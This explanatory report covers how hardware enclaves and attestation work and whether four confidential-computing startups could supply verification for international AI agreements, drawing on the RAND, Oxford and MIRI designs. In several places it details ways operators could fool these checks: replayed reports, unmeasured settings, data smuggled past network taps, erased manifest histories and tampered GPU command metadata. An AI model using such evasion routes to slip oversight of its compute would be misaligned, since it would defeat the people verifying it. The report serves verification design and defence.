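# Confidential-computing startups as suppliers of AI verification infrastructure

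## How enclaves prove what a computer is running

Confidential computing lets users run software on a computer whose owner they do not trust. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment (TEE), whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The processor can also sign a report of which program it loaded there, and a remote party can check the signature. Much of the demand comes from organisations that hold other people's private data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists American privacy laws for health records and bank customers among the reasons to buy. Could firms that sell privacy to banks and hospitals also supply tools for checking an AI agreement between states?

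Such tools are needed because, as in arms control, states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways of checking. One relies on security features built into AI chips, including confidential computing. The researchers think this method could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but they also cite unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers as drawbacks.

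Fortanix sells software that checks enclaves and releases encryption keys to the ones that pass. Anjuna sells software for moving existing applications into enclaves without rewriting them. Edgeless Systems, a German firm, makes Contrast, which runs packaged applications inside enclaves. Opaque Systems sells a platform for running data analysis and AI on confidential data.

All four startups write software that runs on other companies' chips. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, for instance, puts two Fortanix products on AMD or Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). The evidence an inspector would receive therefore starts in hardware the startups did not design. Their software collects that evidence, checks it and acts on the result.

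### Hiding memory from the machine's owner

A program called the hypervisor divides an ordinary cloud server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor manages the memory of all of them, so whoever controls it can read all of that memory.

Enclave hardware protects a program's memory through isolation and encryption. The chip blocks access to that memory from outside the enclave. It also encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. The key sits in registers that no software can reach, so the hypervisor still allocates memory but handles only ciphertext. Encryption does not hide which memory the program uses or when, as Gloria Z notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a fellowship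 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

None of this gives a remote user reason to believe the protection is on. A dishonest operator could run an ordinary virtual machine and call it an enclave, or start a real enclave with an altered program that copies the data out. Attestation, the signed report, is meant to rule out both.

### From the start-up measurement to the signed report

The process begins with a hash, a short string computed from a piece of data. Changing a single bit of the data gives an entirely different string, and finding other data with the same hash should be infeasible. The hardware records a hash of the software it loads into an enclave, and this recorded hash is called a measurement.

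Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* sets out how this works on AMD's chips. A separate security processor takes the measurement while the virtual machine starts. Each time the hypervisor hands over a page (a fixed-size block of memory), the security processor updates a running digest:

`digest := Hash(digest || page || page metadata)`

The double bars mean the items are joined end to end. Because each digest feeds into the next, the final value depends on every page and the order in which they arrived. The security processor aborts the start if its result differs from the expected value, which Contrast supplies in advance. The measurement covers the core of the operating system (the kernel), a small initial file system and the kernel's start-up options.

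A hash alone proves little, since an operator could compute the hash of the approved program and send it while running another one. The chip therefore has to sign the hash. Each chip derives a private signing key from a unique secret set at the factory. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. AMD's security processor mixes the version numbers of its firmware into the derivation, so a chip with outdated firmware signs with a different key from one with the latest fixes, and a checker can tell them apart.

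The checker also needs a reason to think that the public key belongs to a genuine AMD processor and not to a laptop imitating one. AMD provides a certificate for the key. An intermediate AMD certificate signs that one, and AMD's root certificate signs the intermediate. Nobody else vouches for the root certificate, so a checker who doesn't accept it has no basis for accepting the report. The manufacturer's keys and the secret in the chip together form the root of trust, on which every attestation depends. Gloria Z points out that, as a result, anyone who obtains a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for any program without possessing the chip.

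An operator could still cheat by running the approved program once, then reusing its report for later checks while the machine runs something else. To prevent this, the checker sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the chip includes it in the signed report. An old report would contain the wrong number. The signed field in Contrast combines the nonce with the public key that the enclave uses for encrypted connections. Without the key, an operator could forward a genuine report from one enclave and then connect the checker to a different machine.

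Intel's version adds a signing step. The processor produces a report, and a small program on the same host confirms that the report came from that host, then signs it to create what Intel calls a quote. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run the machines, lets the recipient choose what to check, which can include the certificate chain, the firmware versions, the measurement and the nonce. Intel supplies the reference data for checking quotes, including the lists of revoked certificates, and this data currently expires 30 days after download.

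In commercial use, a report mostly serves to unlock something. NVIDIA describes a typical case: an AI company wants to install its model in a customer's data centre without letting the customer copy it, and the customer wants to use the model without sending its data to the AI company. The solution is attested key release, which NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* breaks down roughly as follows:

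1. The AI company builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The customer starts the image in an enclave on its own machines.
3. A verifier sends a nonce, and the enclave returns evidence from the CPU and the GPU along with the measurements of its software.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key into the enclave over a secure channel.

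A customer who starts a modified image ends up with an encrypted file and no key.

### Processes, virtual machines and GPUs

Enclaves differ in how much they enclose. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early design, protect a single application process and leave the operating system outside. That limits the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. But early enclaves of this kind had little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them.

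Confidential virtual machines isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP both work this way, and ordinary software can run in them without being rewritten. But the trusted computing base then includes an operating-system kernel, and an attacker who takes over the kernel after start-up can replace programs without changing the launch measurement.

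Intel's newer design, TDX, still depends on SGX because the program that signs TDX quotes is an SGX enclave. If someone extracts the signing key from that enclave, TDX quotes can no longer be trusted either.

Neither design is enough for modern AI, which runs mostly on GPUs with their own processors and memory. NVIDIA added an enclave mode to its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation. NVIDIA has published few details of how the mode works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs its workings on an H100, partly from intercepted traffic between the GPU and its drivers.

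The GPU cannot form an enclave alone; it needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The virtual machine encrypts its data and places it in a shared buffer, and the GPU copies and decrypts it. Edgeless Systems explains that the GPU then works on plaintext in its own memory, which the hardware blocks the operator from reading directly. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, while Blackwell encrypts it.

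The GPU produces its own attestation report, signed with a key it derives from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA's root. The report holds 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a valid report shows that NVIDIA made the GPU and that the GPU is running in confidential mode. The report identifies the device, its firmware and its driver, but not the AI model or the training code, so evidence about the workload has to come from the CPU side.

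For this reason *C8s* (2026), a design for running enclaves across many servers, treats the CPU as the trust anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report. Intel (2026) offers a service that combines the two kinds of evidence. Software on the server collects a TDX quote from the CPU and attestation reports from up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the quote itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and returns one signed token with both sets of results.

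The arrangement depends on both Intel and NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel also offers a local verifier that avoids the live call, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. This dependence is an availability problem for a bank, but for a state under inspection it would mean that inspectors judge its machines against data supplied by two American companies.

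The GPU's security is harder to judge than the CPU's. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the position of a hostile operator. With the enclave mode on, 99.78 per cent of the fields read as zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what they all do. The researchers also found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying metadata unencrypted. A hostile operator could alter some of it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. This falls well short of reading the model, but it matters to an inspector who needs to know that the GPU is running the commands it was sent. The researchers had to find the weakness without specifications, and they disclosed their findings to NVIDIA. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the mode is meant to withstand, which is a serious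 gap when the operator is a state.

### Hidden data, loaded code and correct code

Enclaves address whether data is hidden and whether the stated code was loaded, but not whether the code does what it should. People who say that an enclave "proves" something about an AI system may mean any of the three. The word "attestation" can cause the same confusion. RAND, on the same page that explains enclaves, defines it as assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness, but a chip's signed report contains no information about such properties.

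Encryption alone does not keep a user's data private, because the program loaded into the enclave can send the data elsewhere. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant in a cloud enclave and confirms that the cloud company has loaded exactly the right program. That program sends each prompt to an outside company's model, so the outside company reads every prompt even though the enclave has not failed. A user who cares about privacy therefore also has to consider what the program does with the data.

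An inspector, by contrast, needs confidence in the code more than secrecy. The inspected state already owns the machines and, in most cases, the data and models on them, so secrecy would mainly protect that state from the inspector, who could receive a report about the software without seeing the model.

That confidence extends only to what is measured. AWS's customer guide, *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, states that the launch measurement validates the initial boot code. If a setting that affects the program's behaviour is not in the measured files, the operator can change it and still present a valid report. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design, citing environment variables and feature flags as examples.

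Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, extends what the measurement covers by including a commitment to a configuration file in the measured start-up options. A small boot program, also measured, then enforces the file's requirements and collects the GPU's attestation before the main software runs.

People have to read and test the code to find out whether it is correct. Suppose an agreement required every AI data centre to run a program that logs each training run. A valid report would show that a genuine chip had loaded the program with the agreed hash. If the program failed to log runs below a certain size, by mistake or by design, the report would look the same. An inspector would have to find the fault in the source code and know that the source code matches the hash.

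A reproducible build provides that match, because anyone can turn the same source into an identical program and compare the two. Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are still not the norm, and that AI inference software may be especially hard to build reproducibly because it tends to be complex and closed-source.

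## What an inspector would need from an enclave supplier

An inspector who has matched source code to a hash can work out what one program on one machine does. But an agreement between states would cover whole data centres running many programs for months, so most proposals start with companies declaring which AI chips they own and what they used them for. An inspector then checks these declarations, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states declare about nuclear material.

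### Accurate, within the rules and complete

In an example from Gloria Z, a company declares that its data centre, with 10,000 GPUs, runs only a particular set of models for users. The company backs up the claim with a log of its workloads. One entry might record that a given server ran model M on data X at a given time and produced output Y. The entry contains hashes of the model, data and output, so the inspector cannot read the originals. The hashes also commit the company to those originals. If the inspector later asks to test them, the company cannot hand over different ones, because the hashes would not match.

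A log entry can still be false. The company may have used a different model from the one it declared, or it may have overstated how much computing the job took and used the spare chips for something else.

An accurate entry may describe something the agreement forbids. Baker and colleagues mention a developer that declares it has deployed a model and hopes the inspector won't notice that the model lacked a required approval. Even if every entry is accurate and within the rules, the log may be incomplete, meaning that it leaves out some of the relevant computing.

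Omissions can involve undeclared work on declared chips, or undeclared chips. Enclaves might help expose undeclared work, but they can do very little about undeclared chips, because an inspector cannot request a signed report from a machine without knowing it exists. Inspectors would have to find hidden chips in other ways, such as by tracking them from the factory or relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

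Nobody expects a log to cover every calculation. Gloria Z asks for an upper bound on undeclared computing. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of enforcement methods, describes agreements that set a threshold above which a violation becomes possible, and it requires checks on all computing above that threshold. Baker and colleagues are concerned with the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They point out that two omissions just below the limit, one on declared chips and one on hidden chips, could add up to a violation. They suggest halving the limit for each.

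A state that wants to cheat will look for the easiest check to beat. Baker and colleagues conclude that an inspection regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part. A supplier whose product gives excellent evidence that declarations are accurate may therefore add very little if nobody can tell how much computing they leave out.

### Enclaves in the RAND, Oxford and MIRI designs

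The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues describes six layers of verification, which use AI chips' built-in features, network taps, sensors that measure things like power draw, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If fully implemented, each layer would check all the requirements on its own, so the others would still work if one failed.

Confidential computing is an optional part of the layer built into the chips. The essential part is secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. The chip maker normally approves this software, though Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that power to an inspector.

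The approved software could then keep records. When a company loads a job, it would label which parts of memory hold the model and the data. The system software would check those labels against what the job does, and the chip would sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced the result. The chip could also store a count of the certificates where the company cannot edit it, which would expose any deletions. The inspector could add up the GPU-hours on the certificates and compare the total with the hours the declared chips were running. Checking the labels is the hard part, because a company could disguise a forbidden model as harmless data. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

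Confidential computing would let the inspector test a model without being able to copy it, and would keep the company from reading the test questions and training the model to pass. Baker and colleagues consider this helpful but "not required". That leaves the four startups a fairly modest role, since secure boot comes from the chip makers.

Enclaves could interfere with another layer of verification, the network tap. A tap helps an inspector only if the inspector can eventually read the traffic, and confidential computing can encrypt the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues suggest either disclosing the keys only to chips that the inspected party oversees, or switching confidential computing off during normal work and using it for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. The second option would not suit a bank that buys enclaves for privacy, because it wants them on all the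 time.

Relying on features inside the chips is also a financial risk, because engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of chip-based methods, concludes that enclaves need more research and development before regulators or treaty bodies could use them to check work on AI chips. It considers NVIDIA's Hopper version the most relevant one available, because the enclave extends to the AI chip itself.

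Enclaves have a larger part in the Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which describes an ideal called verifiable confidential computing. An operator would keep its work completely secret but could later prove exactly what it had run, with nothing left out. No existing system does this, so the report proposes two ways of approximating it.

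In both versions, the operator's data centre produces a stream of commitments while it works. These come either from enclaves on the operator's own chips or from special network hardware that computes them from the traffic between machines. Later the operator encrypts the underlying data and sends it to a second data centre, on neutral ground, that both states have inspected. The commitments show that the data is genuine. The neutral site then runs the inspector's tests on the data, shows both sides the results, and deletes the data.

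Even the network version uses confidential computing at the neutral site, to hide the operator's data from the inspector and the inspector's tests from the operator. Either version could therefore need an enclave supplier. The supplier's job would probably be easier at the neutral site, because the state under inspection would not control the building.

Harack and colleagues think states could roll out the enclave version quickly, because some leading AI chips already have the necessary features. The network version needs more research. Both depend on inspecting the hardware and then monitoring it continuously. The researchers accept that a state with strong cyber capabilities might find flaws in confidential computing that let it steal data or corrupt the checks. They also note that, under either version, an AI system that uses the internet while it works can move data in and out in ways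 that may be impossible to verify.

Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started" and suits work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. Harack would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

The main evidence that it can work at all is a pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit, with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without showing that data to each other. Harack thinks others could use the same approach at scale today. But everyone in the pilot wanted it to succeed, so it provides little evidence about whether the approach would work against an operator who wants to cheat.

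The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives enclaves a narrower role. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart covers how to track chips, rule out large training runs, and certify tests of AI models. For tracking, it favours either on-site inspections to count chips, which states could start almost immediately, or chips that confirm their own location. To rule out training, inspectors could read activity logs, re-run some of the work on hardware both sides trust, or look for the power use and network traffic typical of large training runs.

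An inspector would need enclaves mainly for the tests. A company might submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. An enclave could show that the tested model has the same code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the model the company trained or deployed. MIRI expects minimal versions of this soon, but warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

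### A design that needs no mutually trusted chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), also hosted by MIRI, proposes a system that does not use enclaves as its foundation. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cooperate to cheat, and the inspecting side may be just as hostile and may want to steal the other side's models. Cankaya thinks such states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

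The design therefore watches the machines from outside:

1. Network taps at the edge of each group of AI servers hash all the traffic that passes. Both the operator and the inspector receive the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which jobs.
3. The inspector picks hashes at random, possibly long afterwards, and demands the originals.
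4. The operator feeds the originals into a sealed auditing environment inside its own data centre. This contains at least three sets of computers from different supply chains: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts.
5. Each set checks the originals against the hashes, runs the computation again and applies the agreed rules.
6. A result leaves the environment only if all the sets agree.

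Both sides have to trust only simple physical parts. A fibre splitter, for example, can be made of fused glass strands, which either side can examine under a microscope. Guards, cameras and sensors protect the rest. Cankaya prefers this to designing a chip that both sides could trust, because in three decades of trying to build mutually trusted electronics, arms-control researchers have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

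Random checks keep the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

With 300 checks, an inspector has a 95 per cent chance of catching a company that falsifies 1 per cent of its records. For the same chance of catching one that falsifies 0.1 per cent, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. These odds favour the inspector, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to escape detection every time.

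However, the formula applies only to traffic that the taps record. An operator could smuggle data past them by radio or through the power lines, so the design also needs filters, jammers and enclosures. Hidden data centres are a separate problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops a version of the tap, explicitly excludes undeclared computing.

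Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya wants states to be able to install it within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the cost of the monitored hardware. But some components have been described but not built, including a fixed-circuitry version of the device that strips hidden signals out of network traffic.

Verification here would no longer depend on an enclave firm's main product, software that collects and checks signed hardware reports. Some of the other software needed is close to what such a firm already knows how to write. The manifest is probably the easiest piece to supply. It runs on the operator's side, and neither state has to trust it, because the auditing environment would catch a false label. The environment also has to confirm that both sides have signed code before running it, which resembles the check a key service makes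 before releasing a key.

The auditing environment is a bigger job because it has to accept new screening programs as the rules change, re-run AI workloads and release almost no information. Cankaya points to *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and answers only true, false, unsure or error. The protocol relies on enclaves, but Cankaya thinks the software could move to the low-trust setting.

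A firm could also write software for one side's trusted computers. But Cankaya treats software as untrusted unless the state relying on it produced it at home or can formally verify it by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. An American startup could therefore supply the American side without a proof, but China would want one. A defence contractor or a government laboratory could also do most of this work, so the startups would be competing on experience, and their current products would give them no special advantage.

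### Can inspection ride on products that already sell?

Gloria Z is more hopeful about the enclave market and argues that companies may build much of what inspectors need because it is profitable. Gloria Z's premise is that companies already pay for provable privacy. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that run in enclaves. The premise holds only if buyers want evidence they can check, not just a promise from a reputable company.

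*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, notes that Google and Amazon both sell enclaves to cloud customers. But Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which give customers access to AI models, do not offer enclave-protected processing through their programming interfaces. A customer who rents an enclave and puts a model in it can get evidence from the enclave about that model, but cannot get the same evidence about a model rented through either service.

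The next premise is that customers and inspectors would check similar proof. Before connecting to a private AI service, a user's app checks the service's signed report, and an inspector could request the same report. The company could also write inspection rules into the service's code, so that the service logs the computing used in each run, passes every prompt through a safety filter and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident public record. One valid report would then serve both the user and the inspector.

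This works only if the inspector can review the code, but AI companies want to keep some of it secret. Gloria Z is unsure how much that matters. Hiding the model's weights may be harmless if they are just numbers the code operates on, but AI software may be too complicated to judge when part of it is hidden.

An inspector also differs from a customer in caring about all the machines, not just the one that handles the customer's data. Checking one virtual machine is not enough for an inspector, because the operator can start a second, unmonitored one beside it.

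Gloria Z concludes from these premises that inspection could build on products that already sell. States would add a checklist to existing infrastructure instead of forcing companies to adopt something new. This is attractive because enclaves are fast. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model. It needs no trusted hardware but is far slower. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

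The conclusion follows only if commercial pressure pushes security as far as an arms-control agreement requires, and Gloria Z doubts that it will. A company buying enclaves worries about a cloud operator that cuts corners to save money. An inspector faces a state that may have had access to the data centre before the inspection, may have influence over the hardware vendors and can call on its intelligence services. Companies earn very little by making a product that can withstand such an opponent. Gloria Z also expects companies to neglect maintenance by skipping updates, ignoring revoked keys or replacing real checks with empty ones, and would look for those lapses first as an attacker.

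Harack suggests improving the incentive by letting a company use one verification system to show that it follows corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements, which would lower its compliance costs. If regulators accepted such evidence, companies would have a reason to pay for inspection features directly. This demand is a prediction, though, and companies would still have more reason to satisfy a domestic regulator than to hold off a hostile state. The commercial argument seems sound for much of the work of checking accuracy and adherence to rules, but it is weak on completeness and on resistance to the machine's owner, because ordinary customers have little reason to pay for either.

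### Six tests for a supplier

The designs differ in how much they ask of enclaves, but together they suggest what a state should find out before it relies on a firm:

1. Does the product prove which code ran? The evidence has to cover the model and the settings as well as the program, and it has to hold for the whole job, not just for the moment when the machine starts.
2. Does it cover all the computing? A supplier should be able to account for every declared chip, including the time a chip spends outside an enclave. Other methods would still have to find undeclared chips.
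3. Does it withstand the owner? The state under inspection has the machines in its own buildings and can practise an attack on identical ones before trying it.
4. Is the software sound? Baker and colleagues want the designers of each part of the system to disclose how it works. Inspectors must be able to confirm that the disclosed version is the real one, and testers must search it for flaws that someone can then fix.
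5. Will the supplier stay in business? Once a vendor patches a firmware flaw, Gloria Z would treat every machine still running the old version as insecure. Somebody has to keep issuing fixes and new approved hashes for as long as the agreement lasts.
6. Will both sides accept it? Each state has to believe that the supplier is not secretly helping the other. Cankaya's design relaxes this test, since a firm may need the trust of only one side if the other can cross-check its results.

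## What the four firms sell and how it works

A chip with enclave support can start a protected virtual machine and sign a report about it. Someone still has to package the application, decide which measurements to accept, compare each report with them, and withhold the decryption keys until they match. In a white paper, Anjuna argues that customers who tried this alone would have to restructure their applications and hire developers with kernel and cryptographic expertise. All four startups sell software that does this work, and their products overlap considerably. For an inspector, the most important differences are where the reports are checked and who can change the list of approved software.

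Most of these products handle applications as containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, groups containers into small units called pods and decides which server in a cluster runs each pod. Normally an administrator of that server can look inside the pod. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, prevents this by starting each pod in its own confidential virtual machine.

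### Fortanix

Fortanix divides the work between Confidential Computing Manager, which checks the enclaves, and Data Security Manager, which stores the keys. According to Fortanix's *Confidential Computing Manager*, the first product verifies the CPU and GPU together, a check the firm calls composite attestation, before it approves the release of a key. If separate systems checked the two chips, an operator might be able to pair a genuine CPU enclave with a GPU whose enclave mode was off. The product supports Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP processors, along with NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

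Fortanix's Data Security Manager combines key management with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. In October 2025 Fortanix announced a platform for customers' own data centres, developed with NVIDIA, that connects this key store to the attestation check (Fortanix, 2025). The two companies aimed it at healthcare, finance and government.

A year later, Fortanix added support for Confidential Containers, as Salivio (2026) reports in *Fortanix adds confidential containers support for AI*. Customers can use Fortanix's hosted service, run the software themselves or install it on a network with no outside connection. The firm is also writing open-source plug-ins that connect Confidential Containers to its two products. Anuj Jaiswal, Fortanix's chief product officer, says the open-source project already works but enterprises now need it "to run reliably in production".

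Fortanix is largely selling maintenance, which an agreement lasting many years would also need. An inspector could do the basic check for free with Trustee, the verifier and key service that comes with Confidential Containers. NVIDIA tells users to set up Trustee in a trusted environment and connect it to NVIDIA's remote service, which evaluates the GPU evidence.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, on which Fortanix's products handle the keys. The virtual machine has remote login disabled and no administrator shell, so nobody can log in and replace the program after start-up. It can connect only to the key service, the store of container images and NVIDIA's certificate data (or a local copy of that data). The key service releases a production key only after someone has registered the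 hash of the virtual machine's image. Its logs leave out the data that users send.

The set-up passes its four tests if the virtual machine starts, attestation succeeds, a test key arrives and the AI program answers requests. All four tests use an honest set-up. An inspector would care at least as much about tests in which the server should be refused a key, for instance because someone has altered the image.

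### Anjuna

Anjuna's product, Seaglass, lets a customer move an existing application into an enclave without changing its code. In *Confidential Computing for the Data Center* (2026), Ofir Azoulay-Rozanes, a product director at Anjuna, says the customer first converts the application into what the firm calls a Confidential Container, then runs it on any supported enclave hardware. A component called Policy Manager holds passwords and decryption keys and releases them only after checking a report that covers both the application and the environment it runs in.

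Seaglass also hides the differences between several kinds of enclave, so customers can use the same tools on each. A 2024 datasheet from Anjuna lists AMD SEV-SNP, Intel SGX and Nitro Enclaves, which are Amazon's isolated virtual machines. In July 2026 the firm extended Seaglass to AMD servers in customers' own data centres. Policy Manager can run there without an internet connection, which would suit a state that did not want its data centre reporting to an American company.

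Seaglass's weak point is its GPU support. When Anjuna (2023) launched the product, it promised support for Intel TDX and the NVIDIA H100 once they became available. In 2024, NVIDIA described the two companies as collaborating on confidential AI for GPUs. But the product list in Anjuna's July 2025 release notes includes neither TDX nor a GPU product, and the 2026 announcement covers only AMD processors. On this evidence, an inspector could use Seaglass to check which program was running on the CPU, but could learn little about the GPUs, which do most of the AI computing.

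Running unmodified applications would help inspection because a state could put its existing AI software in an enclave without months of rewriting. But the inspector would then have to review all of that software, including code unrelated to the agreement. Azoulay-Rozanes mentions neither public source code nor reproducible builds for Seaglass, Anjuna's own layer, so the inspector would also have to take that layer on trust.

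### Edgeless Systems

Edgeless Systems has made two products for customers who run their own clusters. The older one, Constellation, puts a whole Kubernetes cluster inside confidential virtual machines. The newer one, Contrast, isolates individual workloads and leaves the rest of the cluster, including its administrators, outside the protected area. *Introducing Contrast*, by Moritz Eckert of Edgeless Systems, presents it as a way to manage Confidential Containers in production. In October 2025, Edgeless Systems was still advising customers on when to use each product.

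Contrast checks a deployment in two stages. A program called the Coordinator runs in an enclave inside the operator's cluster and verifies the other workloads. The user then verifies the Coordinator with a command-line tool, according to Edgeless Systems. An inspector could therefore check many workloads through one enclave without trusting the operator to report the results honestly. However, the results would not include a program that never contacts the Coordinator.

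The Coordinator follows a configuration file, and Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* describes its settings. The file contains the approved hashes, the oldest acceptable firmware versions and the keys that can authorise changes. Some of these settings would matter a great deal in an inspection.

By default, the Coordinator accepts a report from any genuine chip of a supported type. An inspector could instead limit it to particular chips by listing their identifiers, which would tie the reports to known machines. But Edgeless Systems warns that someone has to read each identifier on the machine itself, because an operator could redirect a remote request to a chip somewhere else. This option would require at least one visit to the data centre.

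The rules for changing the manifest would need care too. If it lists several owners' keys, the holder of any one of them can replace the manifest alone. If an inspector and a state both listed their keys, hoping to give each a veto, the state could approve new software without the inspector. To prevent this, the inspector could hold the only key or switch updates off. With updates off, though, the parties would have to set up a new deployment to approve any security fix.

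To set the minimum firmware version, users have to download AMD's latest firmware package and look up the current version numbers in its release notes, because AMD offers no convenient list of them. Contrast ignores firmware that an operator has installed only provisionally, because the operator could go back to an older version at any time.

The Coordinator also keeps a history of manifests, linked by hashes so that nobody can alter an old version unnoticed. But removing the Coordinator from the cluster deletes the history, and Edgeless Systems provides a command for clearing it. An operator who controls the cluster could therefore erase the record, so an inspector would have to keep a separate copy.

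Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, comes closest to letting an inspector examine the supplier's own software, because the company publishes its products' source code and supports reproducible builds. The licence allows free testing but requires payment for production use.

Edgeless Systems also offers Privatemode, an AI service for customers who would rather not run a cluster. Its 2024 documentation for Continuum, an AI service with the same purpose, describes how such a service can keep the operator from reading prompts. According to the firm, the user's software first verifies an attestation service and confirms that its manifest matches the user's own copy, then sends it an encryption key. The attestation service passes the key only to AI servers that match the manifest, and those servers can decrypt the user's prompts. An inspector could check the attestation service in the same way, but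 would learn nothing about servers outside the AI service.

### Opaque Systems

Opaque Systems grew out of RISELab, a computing laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, according to an Opaque press release (2026). Its first business was joint data analysis. TDWI's *Opaque Systems Unveils Its First Multiparty Confidential AI and Analytics Platform* (2022) describes a platform that let organisations share encrypted data and run analysis and AI on it together.

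Opaque later moved towards AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. It added Opaque Studio, a tool for building them, described in Security Systems News' *OPAQUE introduces OPAQUE Studio for building Confidential AI Agents*. In May 2026 it bought an Abu Dhabi research institute's technology for training models on confidential data. In June it announced version 3.0 of its platform, which can run in public clouds or on customers' premises.

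According to slides from Opaque Systems (2026), the customer hosts the platform's verifier, secrets manager and audit logger, while a separate part of the platform handles user accounts and configuration. In a sample report, the platform locks the program's environment variables, start-up options and attached storage, and any change to them makes attestation fail. Trail of Bits had criticised WhatsApp's enclave design for leaving settings like these unmeasured. The platform also blocks shell access and sends all network traffic through a proxy inside the enclave.

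The sample is less complete on hardware. Its CPU evidence comes through Microsoft's Azure attestation service, so a reader has to trust Microsoft as well as AMD. A footnote describes the GPU attestation as "illustrative", so the sample is not evidence that the GPU check worked, although the slides list H100s among the supported hardware.

Opaque's most useful work for an inspector is probably TRACE, a format for recording what an AI agent did and under which rules. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page in a public library of Python software, gives an example record. The record includes:

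- the model's name and version, with a hash of its weights
- the type of enclave and its measurement
- a hash of the policy, and whether the software enforced it
- the number of calls the agent made to outside tools, with a hash of the transcript
- details of how and where someone built the program
- the verifier's verdict and a link to a public registry that accepts additions but no deletions

The TRACE record resembles the log entry in Gloria Z's example. But it has no field for the number of chips or the length of the job, so an inspector could not use it to calculate the GPU-hour totals that Baker and colleagues propose.

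The hash of the weights can also be misleading. Many agents send their requests to a model that another company runs elsewhere. An enclave that contains only the agent has no access to the model's weights, so it would have to get the hash from that company. An inspector would want to know which enclave computed the hash.

A related product from Opaque, Confidential MCP, controls what AI agents do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI systems to call outside tools. Confidential MCP runs in an enclave, checks each call against a policy and records the result. It could help enforce limits on how companies use AI agents, but it would not show whether someone was training a model.

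TRACE is still a developer preview, and general support for confidential GPUs is planned for its second version. It no longer depends on Opaque, which handed it to a neutral body in August 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026), the new host, lists AMD, Intel and Microsoft among the developers and reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, though this does not measure how many organisations use the format.

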